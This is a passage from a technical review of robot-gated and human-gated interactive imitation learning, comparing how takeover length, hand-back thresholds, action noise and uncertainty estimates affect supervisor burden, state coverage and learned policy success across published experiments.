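B = L·C + D + w·W,

where W is the number of steps the person has to watch without being in control, and w is the share of that time lost to other work. At w = 0 this is the original formula. At w = 1, and if a robot step takes as long as a human action, HG-DAgger's burden rises from 20.3 to 117.4. ThriftyDAgger is then cheaper for any round trip shorter than about 84 actions. With switching latency at zero for both methods, w only has to exceed 0.24 for HG-DAgger to become the more expensive one. The ranking therefore depends on a quantity that the original formula sets to zero.

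Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, in effect set w to 1. They count every step that the expert has to monitor, which includes steps when the robot is driving under a human-gated method, but only steps when the expert is in control under a robot-gated one. Each method had a budget of 2,000 such steps in their driving simulator. The expert controlled the car for about 400 steps under PVP, a human-gated method, about 900 under HG-DAgger, and about 1,900 under AIM, their own robot-gated method. AIM therefore required almost five times as many human actions as PVP, but slightly fewer monitored steps.

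Cai and colleagues' count has the opposite gap, because it leaves out switching time. A method that interrupts the expert 200 times for one step each scores the same as one that asks for a single takeover of 200 steps. The expert in their experiments was a neural network, so the number of interruptions made no difference to it.

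## State coverage and the gaps short takeovers may leave

Two sessions can take the same amount of a supervisor's time and leave the robot with very different training data. One source of the difference is state coverage, the share of the states the robot will meet that have human actions recorded in or near them. Researchers could measure it as the fraction of states in the robot's later attempts that lie within a chosen distance of a state where a person acted.

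How close a recorded human action must be to be useful depends on the task. Two centimetres away is probably close enough when an arm is moving across an empty table, but probably not when it is pushing a memory card into its slot.

Covering a state requires a record of what a person would do there. While the robot is in control, the log contains only the state and the robot's own action, so the robot can get stuck in the same position a hundred times without improving coverage. A person could record actions in thousands of different arm positions, but these will help little if the robot never goes near most of them. According to *Physical AI*, adding corrections to a growing dataset helps only when they are accurate and cover relevant failures.

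Some theoretical guarantees assume complete coverage. One in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) requires the expert to visit every state with at least some fixed probability β, so that unlimited data would show what the expert recommends everywhere. It needs this assumption because the learner in that setting cannot go back and ask the expert. Even under this assumption, limited data can miss states. If β is 0.001, 1,000 independent samples have up to a 37% chance of missing any particular state.

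### Six human actions in a corridor

For example, a robot might have to move through a corridor of 20 positions, advancing one position with each correct action. It acts reliably at most positions but less reliably at positions 9 to 14.

Suppose each takeover lasts two actions. The person takes control at position 9, acts at 9 and 10, and hands control back at 11. The robot is still in the weak stretch, so it drifts back to 9 and needs help again. Three such takeovers use six human actions and six control switches, but they demonstrate what to do only at positions 9 and 10, three times each. One takeover of six actions covers all six weak positions, brings the robot to 15, and uses two switches.

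Now suppose the policy retrains after each short takeover, and one human action is enough to teach the robot what to do at a position. After the first takeover, the robot gets through positions 9 and 10 on its own, so the second takeover starts at 11 and the third at 13. The three short takeovers now cover the same six positions as the long one. They would do so even without retraining if the robot stayed where the person left it.

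| Pattern | Weak positions with human actions | Control switches | Supervisor burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short takeovers, robot drifts back to 9 | 9 and 10 | 6 | 6L + 6 |
| Three short takeovers, policy retrains after each | 9 to 14 | 6 | 6L + 6 |
| Three short takeovers, robot stays where the person left it | 9 to 14 | 6 | 6L + 6 |
| One long takeover | 9 to 14 | 2 | 2L + 6 |

In this example, short takeovers leave a gap only if the robot loses progress after each hand-back and the policy stays the same between takeovers. The four extra switches add time in every case.

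The general argument for longer takeovers rests on several claims, any of which can be wrong: the robot learns mainly from states where the human acted, a short takeover can end before the robot is back in familiar states or past a difficult stage, the human then gives no actions in the remaining states, and the robot will meet those states later.

### Learning from states where nobody took over

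*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) lists several methods that, like HG-DAgger, discard the robot's own steps. LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger also train their policies only on human actions.

The discarded steps can be useful, however. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, trained a simulated arm to insert a rod into a ring and to load a coffee machine. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, also imitates the robot's own steps, and draws equal numbers of human and robot steps for each training batch. When they applied it to the same data that HG-DAgger had collected, success rose from 75.3% to 87.3% on the threading task and from 69.6% to 85.6% on the coffee task. These figures use the best saved version from each training run, so they are probably a little high.

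The added steps are the robot's own and contain no new human actions, so they cannot have filled gaps in the human data. Mandlekar and colleagues say the gain comes from keeping the robot closer to its old path, which leads to the states where a person did act. Without those steps in training, they explain, the policy can change its behaviour a lot from one round to the next and start making new mistakes. If they are right, coverage improves because the robot stays nearer to the existing human data.

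Other methods learn from the person's decision not to step in. *MILE* (2025) models how people decide to take over, so the robot can also learn something about what the person wanted from stretches without a takeover. Like the penalties that Luo and colleagues use in RLIF, these stretches indicate whether the robot was doing well, but not which action would have been better.

Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, try to supply the missing actions. Their method, SeRA, saves a copy of the policy after each round of training. It then computes the actions that later copies would take in states where an earlier version was in control. If there are enough later copies and their actions vary little, the newest copy's action becomes a training label. Because the copies could share an error, SeRA accepts any action within a set distance of the label instead of training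 the robot to match it exactly. That distance is the gap between the label and the robot's original action.

On a real tomato-picking task, SeRA succeeded 80% of the time, against 40% for a similar method that learned only from the human corrections. Both had the same human feedback and training budget. This is good evidence that the robot can learn from states where no one took over. But the labels still come from policies that learned from people. In the corridor, if every recorded action is at position 9 or 10, later copies have little basis for choosing the right action at 13 and may all choose the same wrong one.

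### When a takeover ends too early

Short takeovers are most harmful at bottlenecks, the parts of a task where only a precise sequence of actions makes progress. In Mandlekar and colleagues' coffee task, the bottlenecks are grasping the pod, inserting it and closing the lid. If control returns to the robot when the pod is halfway into the holder, the person has not shown how to finish inserting it.

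SafeDAgger's rule makes this more likely, because one wrong prediction by its classifier can end the takeover too soon. In the fabric-folding test described above, takeovers averaged about 1.3 actions with SafeDAgger's rule and about 4 with LazyDAgger's. With SafeDAgger's rule, six of the ten trials got as far as smoothing the fabric and four aligned it, while all ten did both with LazyDAgger's. Hoque and colleagues attribute SafeDAgger's poor result to takeovers too short to get through the bottlenecks.

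That test supports the claim that takeovers can end too early, but it cannot show what the robot would have failed to learn, because the policy did not update during it. The test also differs from the corridor, where the robot loses the ground it has gained. Hoque and colleagues describe the robot under SafeDAgger's rule as making progress too slowly, which would not have left a gap in coverage in the corridor.

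A takeover can be short without ending too early. If a person straightens a tilted card in two actions and the robot can do the rest, two actions is the right length. Mandlekar and colleagues expect people who decide for themselves when to intervene to take control when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and return it once the robot is through. Handing back control too early is therefore mainly a risk when a system makes the decision, although people can misjudge it too.

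Reaction time makes the problem worse for methods that learn which states to avoid. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains that when a driver reacts late, the bad states in Spencer and colleagues' method continue until shortly before the hand-back. A takeover that ends too early may therefore contain few or no good states.

### Whether later training fills the gap

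A gap matters less if the next takeover can fill it, which depends partly on how often the policy updates. ThriftyDAgger updates after every episode. LazyDAgger updated every 20 steps in simulated fabric smoothing but every 5,000 in the simulated running and walking tasks. Many takeovers can happen in 5,000 steps, possibly all at the same weak spot because the policy hasn't changed.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested how much the retraining schedule matters by having one operator collect all the human-controlled steps in a single large round, instead of the usual three rounds with retraining in between. Final success rates did not differ significantly on the threading task, but the single round was about 7% worse on the coffee task. The team suggests that longer tasks with more bottlenecks benefit more from retraining, because one version of the policy may not reach enough of the states that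 need correcting. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one operator and two tasks, but it fits the corridor, where the robot reaches position 13 only after it has learned to get past 10.

Retraining may not work as neatly as it does in the corridor, though. A neural network usually needs more than one example, and an update that corrects the robot's action at position 9 could also change what it does at position 5.

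The gap may also be smaller than it appears from the takeovers alone. Robots usually start with demonstrations (30 per operator in Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments), which contain human actions for every stage of the task. These demonstrations may lack the tilts or offsets that the robot's own mistakes produce. A network can also generalise from nearby states, so actions at positions 9 and 10 might teach the robot enough to handle 11. Such generalisation is less likely to work at a bottleneck, where a small error in the action can ruin the attempt.

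### Whether the robot will meet those states again

Some gaps in state coverage hardly matter because the robot rarely reaches the uncovered states. If a robot reaches an uncovered state in 5% of its attempts and fails half the time it gets there, the gap lowers its autonomous success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The loss rises to 50 points if every attempt has to pass through that state.

The robot is most likely to meet uncovered states again at a bottleneck, because it cannot avoid passing through. It is less likely to return to states that it reaches only by making a mistake. If training removes the mistake, the robot rarely needs to know how to recover from it. But Mandlekar and colleagues point out that policies change between rounds, so a robot may also start visiting states that looked irrelevant when the person was correcting it. Coverage measured against the old policy's path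 can therefore be wrong for the new policy.

### Six errors or one long correction

So far, the short takeovers have all started from the same error. They can have an advantage over one long takeover if they start from different errors. For example, a person can divide twelve actions into six takeovers of two actions each, which start from six different errors instead of one.

Whether the short takeovers teach more depends on how many actions it takes to correct an error. The table below shows how many errors the person corrects completely, assuming that every takeover starts from a different error and that the policy does not retrain between takeovers.

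| Use of twelve human actions | Control switches | Each correction takes 2 actions | Each takes 6 | Each takes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six takeovers of 2 actions | 12 | 6 errors | 0 | 0 |
| Two takeovers of 6 actions | 4 | 2 errors | 2 errors | 0 |
| One takeover of 12 actions | 2 | 1 error | 1 error | 1 error |

In each column, the best takeover is as long as the correction. A shorter one leaves the correction unfinished, and a longer one uses human actions that could have helped correct another error. The zeros slightly understate the value of short takeovers, because two actions at the start of a long correction still show the robot which way to go.

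DAgger's reason for labelling the learner's own states is also a reason to prefer takeovers from many starting points. Only the first state in a takeover is one the robot reached entirely by itself, because every later state depends partly on the person's actions. Six short takeovers therefore record human actions in six such states, while one long takeover records them in only one. The longer a takeover lasts, the more its data resemble an ordinary demonstration. A takeover that lasts from the first step to the last is a demonstration, which brings back covariate shift.

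Mandlekar and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage of starting from the robot's errors can be small. With equal numbers of human-controlled samples, HG-DAgger reached 75.3% on the threading task and complete demonstrations reached 76.7%. On the coffee task, HG-DAgger reached 69.6% and complete demonstrations 64.9%. Both differences are well within the spread between runs. The experiment can't separate two possible reasons for the small advantage. Much of each takeover may have resembled a demonstration anyway, or HG-DAgger may have done worse because it discarded the robot's own steps, since adding them back gave a clear improvement.

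Short takeovers have a further disadvantage with many current policies, which predict a chunk of several future actions at once. One simple training method uses only chunks in which the person controlled every step. If a chunk has T actions, a takeover of n actions then provides n − T + 1 training examples, or none if n is smaller than T. With chunks of ten actions, one takeover of twelve actions provides three examples, while six takeovers of two actions provide none. Changing the training method can reduce this loss of examples. Li and colleagues keep the partly labelled chunks and calculate the training error only over the steps that have a human action or an accepted label.

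### Estimating coverage while the robot runs

A robot-gated system needs a sign that the robot has entered a poorly covered state. In most tasks it can't check this directly, because camera images have too many possible values to count, so researchers use several substitutes.

ThriftyDAgger uses disagreement within an ensemble, a set of policies each trained on a different random resample of the human data. The policies should propose similar actions where the data are plentiful and are more likely to differ where the data are sparse. The system calculates the variance of each component of the proposed action across the ensemble, then averages over the components. If three policies propose to move the gripper by 9, 10 and 11 millimetres, the variance is about 0.7, compared with about 43 if they propose 2, 10 and 18 millimetres. For a target request rate of 1%, the threshold for requesting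 help is set so that 99% of previously visited states fall below it.

The policies in an ensemble can agree and all be wrong, as SeRA's saved copies can. A robot can also fail in states that its training data covers well. Hoque and colleagues give the example of moving an eating utensil close to someone's mouth, which may be familiar but allows very little error. ThriftyDAgger therefore also estimates the risk of failure.

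*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) instead measures how far the robot is from stored successes, which are the trajectories used to train the policy. Each stored entry combines a numerical summary of the camera images with the 40 actions that followed. During a run, the system finds up to 16 entries whose images best match the current ones. It takes the score from the worst-matching camera, so a good match in one camera can't hide a mismatch in another. It then compares the robot's proposed actions with the stored ones, separately for each arm. A visual match alone would not show that the proposed movement is appropriate, because similar images can come from different stages of a task.

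The two comparisons detect different problems. In ten trials, the researchers moved a box by 5 centimetres so that the robot would fail to grasp its lid. The complete system called in the operator every time it should have. Without the visual comparison, it never called the operator, because the proposed actions still resembled stored ones. The system caught 90% of the failures without the action comparison, but returned control to the robot much less reliably.

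Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, look inside the policy. They use vision-language-action models, in which one part processes the images and the instruction and passes a long list of numbers, called features, to the part that generates movements. From the demonstrations, they calculate the average feature vector μ and the main directions in which the features vary. If P is the projection onto those directions, then the residual for a new feature vector z is

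‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖,

which is the size of whatever the main directions cannot account for. The robot requests help when the residual exceeds a threshold based on the largest residuals in separate successful runs.

A large residual means that the current features don't fit the pattern of the demonstrations, but a small one can occur even far from any recorded human action. For example, if the demonstrations differ mostly in how far left an object lies, an object much further left than in any of them could still produce a small residual.

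Zhao and colleagues scored the residual on how well it separates failed runs from successful ones, with 100% meaning perfect separation. It scored at least 87% in 14 of 15 combinations of task and model, and 61% in the other, so it was usually a good warning of failure in their simulations. These results are weaker evidence that the residual measures coverage, because a robot can fail in a well-covered state and succeed in an uncovered one.

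### Studies that count states

The LazyDAgger paper argues that longer takeovers produce more useful data. It reports reward, human actions and control switches, but doesn't directly measure which states were visited. In its fabric results, "coverage" means the share of the background that the cloth covers, not the range of states visited. Better rewards are consistent with better state coverage, but they don't show that coverage was the cause.

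Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch (2020) measured state coverage in *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans*, though their study had no takeovers. They recorded 32 minutes of a person playing freely with a simulated robot and the objects on a desk, trained a policy to imitate the play, and used the policy to generate more play. They then divided the range of possible states into bins and counted how many the data reached. Shorter episodes reached more bins, probably because each one began from a randomly chosen moment in the human play. Short takeovers that start from many different errors have a similar advantage.

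However, the count did not reliably predict the final policy's success. Adding ten hours of the imitated play raised average success over 18 tasks from 65.6% to 74.6%. The same amount of play from a smaller network gave only 54.2%, worse than the human data alone, and adding random movements also lowered success. Success evidently depended on the robot's actions in the states it visited as well as the number of states.

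Zhao and colleagues measure relevance instead. They mark the stage of the task that the robot needs to learn, such as grasping an object in an unfamiliar pose. They calculate the share of recorded expert actions that fall within that stage and stay close to a successful reference. In their simulations, where a scripted supervisor finishes every episode it takes over, methods with a higher share tended to produce better policies.

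The share of human actions that fall in the weak stretch can be high even when parts of the stretch have no human action. In the corridor, a person who takes over at the start and continues to the end performs 20 actions, and six of them (30%) are in the weak stretch. Taking over at position 9 instead raises the share to 50%. The three short takeovers that record only positions 9 and 10 would have a share of 100%, but they leave four of the six weak positions with no human action.

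Researchers could test the argument for longer takeovers directly by training one policy with short takeovers and another with long ones, using the same number of human actions and the same retraining schedule. They could then let both robots run unaided, record how far each state they reach is from the nearest state where a human acted, and check whether the robots fail more often where that distance is large.

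## Rules that lengthen takeovers, and the tests of them

In 2021, Hoque and colleagues published LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, two robot-gated methods that lengthen takeovers by making it harder for the robot to regain control. In most of their tests, robots trained with these methods did better than robots trained with SafeDAgger. But takeover length was rarely the only difference. In some tests they also added noise to the supervisor's actions, and in several the robot received more human data, so longer takeovers can't explain all of the improvement.

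### How LazyDAgger works

LazyDAgger starts with demonstrations. Hoque and colleagues train the policy on 70% of the recorded actions and keep the other 30% for the classifier, which also learns from the first part. The separate data matter because a policy's errors look unrealistically small on examples it has trained on. The robot then starts to practise, and the following happens at each step:

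1. While the robot is in control, the classifier predicts whether the action discrepancy is at least β_H, the takeover threshold. If so, the person takes over.
2. The person chooses an action, and the system saves it with the current state as a training example.
3. The system adds random Gaussian noise to the action, and the robot executes the noisy version.
4. The system compares the person's original action with the one the policy proposed in the same state. Control returns to the robot only if the discrepancy is below β_R, the hand-back threshold, which is normally lower than β_H.

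After a set number of steps, the policy and the classifier retrain on the enlarged dataset.

LazyDAgger starts takeovers the same way as SafeDAgger but ends them differently. SafeDAgger relies on the classifier's prediction even while the person is acting, when the actual discrepancy is available. LazyDAgger uses the actual discrepancy and sets a stricter threshold for ending a takeover than for starting one. Control engineers call the gap between two such thresholds a hysteresis band. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21 has one, which stops it from switching repeatedly around a single temperature.

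In the invented example below, a robot arm makes 12 moves. β_H is 10 millimetres and β_R is 4 millimetres. The classifier misses the large discrepancy at step 4. R means the robot acts, and H means the human acts.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action discrepancy (mm) | 3 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
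| Classifier predicts 10 mm or more | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| SafeDAgger | R | R | H | R | H | R | R | H | R | R | R | R |
| Actual discrepancy, hand-back below 10 mm | R | R | H | H | H | H | R | H | H | R | R | R |
| LazyDAgger, hand-back below 4 mm | R | R | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | R |

SafeDAgger's rule produces three takeovers of one action each. Using the actual discrepancy corrects the classifier's mistake at step 4, but the robot still regains control at step 7, just before it needs help again. LazyDAgger's stricter threshold merges the takeovers into one of nine actions. Control switches fall from six to four to two, while human actions rise from three to six to nine. LazyDAgger therefore takes less of the person's time than SafeDAgger here only if a switch takes longer than 1.5 actions.

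The example uses the same discrepancies under all three rules, but in practice they would depend on who had been in control. For any fixed sequence of states, however, the person controls at least as many steps under LazyDAgger's rule as under SafeDAgger's with the same classifier. Under LazyDAgger's rule, the person acts whenever the classifier flags a state, and also whenever the previous human action failed the hand-back test. These extra actions always continue an existing takeover, so they can merge takeovers but not create new ones.

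The hand-back test depends on how consistent the person is. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* that people may choose different actions in the same state, which makes the discrepancy a noisy measure. If a person's choices vary by about 5 millimetres, the discrepancy will often exceed a 4-millimetre threshold even when the robot has learned the task well, and the person will stay in control unnecessarily.

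Someone also has to choose the thresholds. Hoque and colleagues start with a value that labels about 20% of the demonstration data as unsafe. They raise β_H until the robot requests help less often but still learns well, and then lower β_R to lengthen the takeovers. Each change requires rerunning the experiment, which they acknowledge takes up the supervisor's time unnecessarily.

### Where the noise comes from

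LazyDAgger adds noise to widen the range of states the robot visits during a takeover. Without the noise, a skilled person might bring the robot straight back to familiar states and show only one way of recovering.

The idea comes from *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a method for including recoveries in demonstrations without letting a poorly trained policy control the robot. It disturbs the robot while the supervisor demonstrates the task. If a person is lowering a memory card towards its slot and the noise pushes it 2 millimetres to the left, the person's next action moves it back to the right. The data then include a correction that a careful demonstrator would otherwise seldom need to make. The policy learns from the action the person intended, not the disturbed version.

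The noise should resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make. Laskey and colleagues justify this with a limit on covariate shift, measured as the difference between the policy's expected total error on the training states and on the states it reaches by itself. If the error at each of T steps is between 0 and 1, then

covariate shift ≤ T √(½ D),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the noisy supervisor's trajectories from the robot's, a measure of how poorly the first account for the second. If the supervisor always chooses the same action in a given state and there is no noise, then D is infinite as soon as the robot can do anything else, and the limit is useless. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, which makes D finite. This doesn't guarantee that the actual shift becomes smaller, and the argument assumes that the noise does not change how the supervisor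 acts.

DART sets the noise by training a policy on the first demonstrations and measuring its errors. If the typical error is 3 millimetres sideways and 1 millimetre vertically, the sideways noise has nine times the variance of the vertical noise. DART then scales the noise to match the total error the researchers expect from the final robot. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), which builds on DART, interprets this noise distribution as the likelihood of the learned policy.

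Four people tested DART by teaching a Toyota robot to push groceries aside and reach a bottle of mustard. Each recorded 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each technique. Success averaged 79% with DART and 49% with ordinary demonstrations. With twice the noise variance, success fell to 72%, possibly because the disturbances were too strong for people to handle well.

These results offer limited support for the noise in LazyDAgger, which has the same strength in every direction and does not adapt to the robot's errors. Laskey and colleagues found that such noise performed poorly in their simulated walking and running tasks. However, they added noise with a variance of 1 to whole demonstrations, while LazyDAgger used a variance of at most 0.3 and added noise only during takeovers.

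### How ThriftyDAgger works

Action discrepancy can also be a misleading reason to request help. A gripper moving through empty space can safely be several centimetres from where a person would put it, but an error of a few millimetres may ruin a grasp. Hoque and colleagues therefore designed ThriftyDAgger to request help when a state is novel or risky. It measures novelty by the disagreement within an ensemble of policies, as described in the previous section.

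To measure risk, a neural network estimates a value Q for the current state and the robot's proposed action. If the robot would reach the goal k steps later, the outcome is worth γᵏ, and if it would never reach the goal, the outcome is worth 0. Q is the expected value of this outcome, and

risk = 1 − Q.

With γ at 0.9999, reaching the goal after 100 steps is worth 0.99, so Q is close to the probability of success. The network learns from the person's actions and from test episodes in which the robot works alone. In the ring-and-peg task, the robot performed ten such episodes after every 2,000 training steps. With a real robot, someone may have to reset the scene after each episode.

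A takeover starts when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It ends only when the action discrepancy and the risk are both low enough. The discrepancy test checks that the robot is in a familiar state, because the risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar ones.

ThriftyDAgger sets all four thresholds from data, so the supervisor only chooses a target request rate. The takeover thresholds for novelty and risk work in the same way. With a target of 1% and 5,000 visited states, the 50 most novel states and the 50 riskiest would trigger requests. The two groups may overlap, so the robot would request help in up to 2% of states. In the ring-and-peg task, Hoque and colleagues report a rate of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk.

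The target rate does not affect the hand-back thresholds, which are the average discrepancy over the states the person visited and the median risk over the states the robot visited. With a target of 1%, risk therefore has to be among the highest 1% to start a takeover but in the lower half to end it. Since risk usually falls as the robot nears its goal, the person may have to complete much of the task before handing back control. Hoque and colleagues note that a different percentile would change the length of takeovers.

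*Physical AI* points out that these rules work only as well as the estimates they use. The robot will fail without requesting help if the risk network underestimates the risk, while an overestimate will make the person keep control longer than necessary.

### LazyDAgger with scripted supervisors

Hoque and colleagues used different settings for LazyDAgger in different tests, including the ring-and-peg task in the ThriftyDAgger paper, so the results are hard to attribute to any one part of the method.

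| Test | Hand-back threshold | Noise variance | Did the policy learn during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | β_H ÷ 10 | 0.30 | yes |
| Walker2D | β_H ÷ 10 | 0.10 | yes |
| Ant | β_H ÷ 2 | 0.05 | yes |
| Fabric smoothing (simulated) | β_H | 0.05 | yes |
| Fabric folding (physical robot) | β_H | none | no |
| Ring and peg (simulated) | β_H ÷ 4 | 0.02 | yes |

The first three tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simulated bodies learn to walk or run. Each policy started from 4,000 recorded actions, and Hoque and colleagues repeated every experiment with three random seeds. They measured how well the policy performed without help after every 5,000 steps of practice.

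LazyDAgger needed 79% fewer control switches than SafeDAgger on HalfCheetah, 56% fewer on Walker2D and 46% fewer on Ant. Its policies matched or outperformed those of every other method, including DAgger, which needed far more supervisor actions. They also outperformed behaviour cloning, which was given extra demonstrations to match the average number of actions LazyDAgger collected in takeovers, so in these simulations supervisor actions were more useful in LazyDAgger's takeovers than in extra demonstrations.

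The hand-back rule may not account for the whole reduction in switches. Hoque and colleagues set SafeDAgger's threshold by the 20% method but tuned LazyDAgger's takeover threshold upwards from that value. A higher threshold reduces the number of requests even if takeovers stay the same length.

Hoque and colleagues also removed parts of LazyDAgger to see whether they were necessary. One version used the classifier instead of the actual discrepancy to decide when to return control. It performed worse on HalfCheetah and Ant but about equally well on Walker2D. Another version left out the noise and performed worse on all three tasks. Both parts seem to help, although the tests used only three seeds and the supervisors for Walker2D and Ant were inconsistent.

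The complete method also collected more supervisor actions than either reduced version. Noise can push the robot away from states where its actions match the supervisor's, which delays the hand-back. Removing the noise therefore changes the variety of states, the length of takeovers and the amount of data at once. To isolate the effect of noise, every version would have to stop after the same number of supervisor actions.

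The most direct evidence about the hysteresis band comes from a search over nine combinations of thresholds in each task. A stricter hand-back threshold tended to increase both the reward and the supervisor's workload, but the takeover threshold affected both more. Each combination appears to have been run only once, and the longer takeovers again produced more data.

### Two fabric tests without a stricter threshold

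In the simulated fabric test, a policy that had learned to smooth a blue cloth had to adapt to a pink one with a finer grid of points and springs one-fifth as stiff. The supervisor was a program that had access to the corners' positions and pulled the corners outwards. Training in the new simulator lasted only 200 steps.

LazyDAgger needed fewer switches than SafeDAgger but more supervisor actions. Hoque and colleagues describe its final coverage of the background as higher than SafeDAgger's in one passage and comparable in another, so the difference was probably small. The two thresholds were equal, so the longer takeovers came from using the actual discrepancy, from the noise, or from both, not from a hysteresis band.

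The physical test is the clearest example of longer takeovers improving the immediate result. A person helped a two-armed industrial robot smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations, and each method had ten trials.

| Outcome | No takeovers | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the fold | 0 | 2 | 8 |
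| Reached the limit of 15 actions | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Moved more than half the fabric out of view | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tried to pick up the fabric in the wrong place | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed to request help when it was needed | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The failures suggest that the longer takeovers worked better because SafeDAgger's takeovers often ended too early, so more trials ran out of actions. Help under either rule prevented the wrong grasps that had ruined most unassisted trials. Missed requests were about equally common under both, as expected, because both used the same classifier to start a takeover.

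Each rule had only ten trials, but if the rules were equally good, a gap at least as wide as eight successes to two would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

The test used equal thresholds and no noise, so the rules differed only in whether they used the predicted or the actual discrepancy to decide when to return control. The classifier learned from a small set of images, many of them altered copies of the same originals, so it probably made many mistakes. A better classifier might have removed much of LazyDAgger's advantage. Because the policy did not learn during the test, the result is not evidence that longer takeovers improve state coverage.

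### Longer takeovers in the ring-and-peg task

For the ring-and-peg task, Hoque and colleagues did measure what the robot learned. Each policy started from the same 30 demonstrations, and after 10,000 steps of training they tested it 100 times without help. In the table below, takeover length is the average number of human actions divided by the average number of takeovers, both from successful training episodes. The total includes failed episodes but not the demonstrations.

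| Method | Human actions per takeover | Total human actions in takeovers | Autonomous successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 5 | 1,540 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 9 | 996 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 14 | 1,705 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 50 | 4,153 | 73 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 44 | 2,555 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 8 | 936 | 49 |

Longer takeovers seem to produce better policies in the first four rows, but not in the last two, which come from versions of ThriftyDAgger with one of its tests removed. The policy succeeded 49 times in both versions, although takeovers averaged 44 actions without the novelty test and only 8 without the risk test. The version with longer takeovers used 2.7 times as many human actions.

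ThriftyDAgger's lead over the other methods is also hard to attribute to takeover length because it collected more than four times as many human actions as LazyDAgger and 2.4 times as many as HG-DAgger. This experiment can't show whether it would have done better than HG-DAgger with the same number.

The comparison between SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger is fairer in this respect, since HG-DAgger used only 11% more human actions. Its takeovers were nearly three times as long, and its policy succeeded more than twice as often. This is some of the better evidence for longer takeovers, but a person decided when HG-DAgger's takeovers started, so the advantage could come from timing as well as length.

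Behaviour cloning had no takeovers but received 15 extra demonstrations, about 1,300 human actions in total. These averaged nearly 90 actions each, longer than the takeovers of any other method, yet the policy succeeded only 24 times, the same as SafeDAgger's. Long stretches of human control evidently did not help much here unless they started in states where the robot needed help.

Each method's totals come from a single training run of 10,000 steps. Testing a policy 100 times gives a fairly precise estimate of its success rate, but another training run could produce a better or worse policy. The smaller differences, such as that between 48 and 57 successes, may therefore not be reliable.

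### Block stacking and help after training

The exception is even clearer in the block-stacking task from the same paper. ThriftyDAgger without its novelty test had by far the longest takeovers, at about 67 actions, but its policy succeeded only 8 times out of 100. HG-DAgger's takeovers averaged 14 actions, and its policy succeeded 56 times. The full ThriftyDAgger averaged 27 actions per takeover and succeeded 52 times.

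Without the novelty test, the robot requested help only 37 times over 69 training episodes and failed in 46 of the episodes. This was probably because the risk network was unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the robot often failed without calling the person, and long takeovers can't make up for those missed calls.

The amount of human data does not explain the results either. In block stacking, SafeDAgger used 2,710 human actions in takeovers and succeeded 3 times. LazyDAgger used fewer than half as many and succeeded 40 times.

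Hoque and colleagues also tested the trained ring-and-peg policies with a person available to help. SafeDAgger completed 17 of 20 trials and LazyDAgger 11, although LazyDAgger had done better in the physical fabric test. LazyDAgger's takeovers were again longer, averaging about 7 actions to SafeDAgger's 5 in successful trials. But it requested help less than half as often, partly because its takeover threshold was nearly twice as high. A robot that rarely requests help can fail more often even if each takeover is long enough. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger completed all 20 trials.

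### Cable routing on a physical robot

In the physical test of ThriftyDAgger, a surgical robot had to guide a cable around four pegs in a figure of eight, using only camera images. The policies started from 25 demonstrations, and training lasted 1,500 steps. Without help, behaviour cloning completed none of 15 trials, HG-DAgger completed 10 and ThriftyDAgger completed 12. With a person available, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger each completed all 15.

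Takeovers averaged about 11 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 9 with HG-DAgger, and the methods used 347 and 301 human actions respectively. Because the takeovers and amounts of data were so similar, it isn't surprising that the policies performed about equally well. The difference of two successes in 15 trials is too small to show that either policy is better.

The gain over behaviour cloning is much larger, but the cloned policy received no extra data to match the takeovers. Adding about 300 actions of ordinary demonstration would have made the comparison fairer. That would have increased the dataset by only about a fifth, though, so the extra actions alone seem unlikely to have raised the successes from none to ten. The test did not include SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger, so it can't show whether shorter takeovers would have worked as well.

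### What later studies tested again

The LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger results above all date from 2021 and come from one research group. Later studies have repeated parts of these methods, usually as baselines for new methods, and have often changed the takeover rules.

Biré and colleagues tested a simplified LazyDAgger that uses the actual difference between the robot's and supervisor's actions to start takeovers as well as end them. This works with a scripted supervisor, but a person would have to keep supplying actions while the robot was in control. They compared it with their own method, RND-DAgger, which requests help in unfamiliar states. RND-DAgger detects these states by training one neural network to copy the output of another with random, fixed weights. The copy's error becomes small in familiar states but stays large in unfamiliar ones.

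RND-DAgger also sets a minimum length for takeovers. The supervisor keeps control until the state has been familiar for a chosen number of consecutive steps. LazyDAgger relies on a single comparison instead, so it could return control in the middle of a difficult stage if the robot and the person happened to agree for one step.

Each round of training ended after the supervisor had provided a set number of actions, so fewer takeovers meant longer ones. The table shows averages over eight runs.

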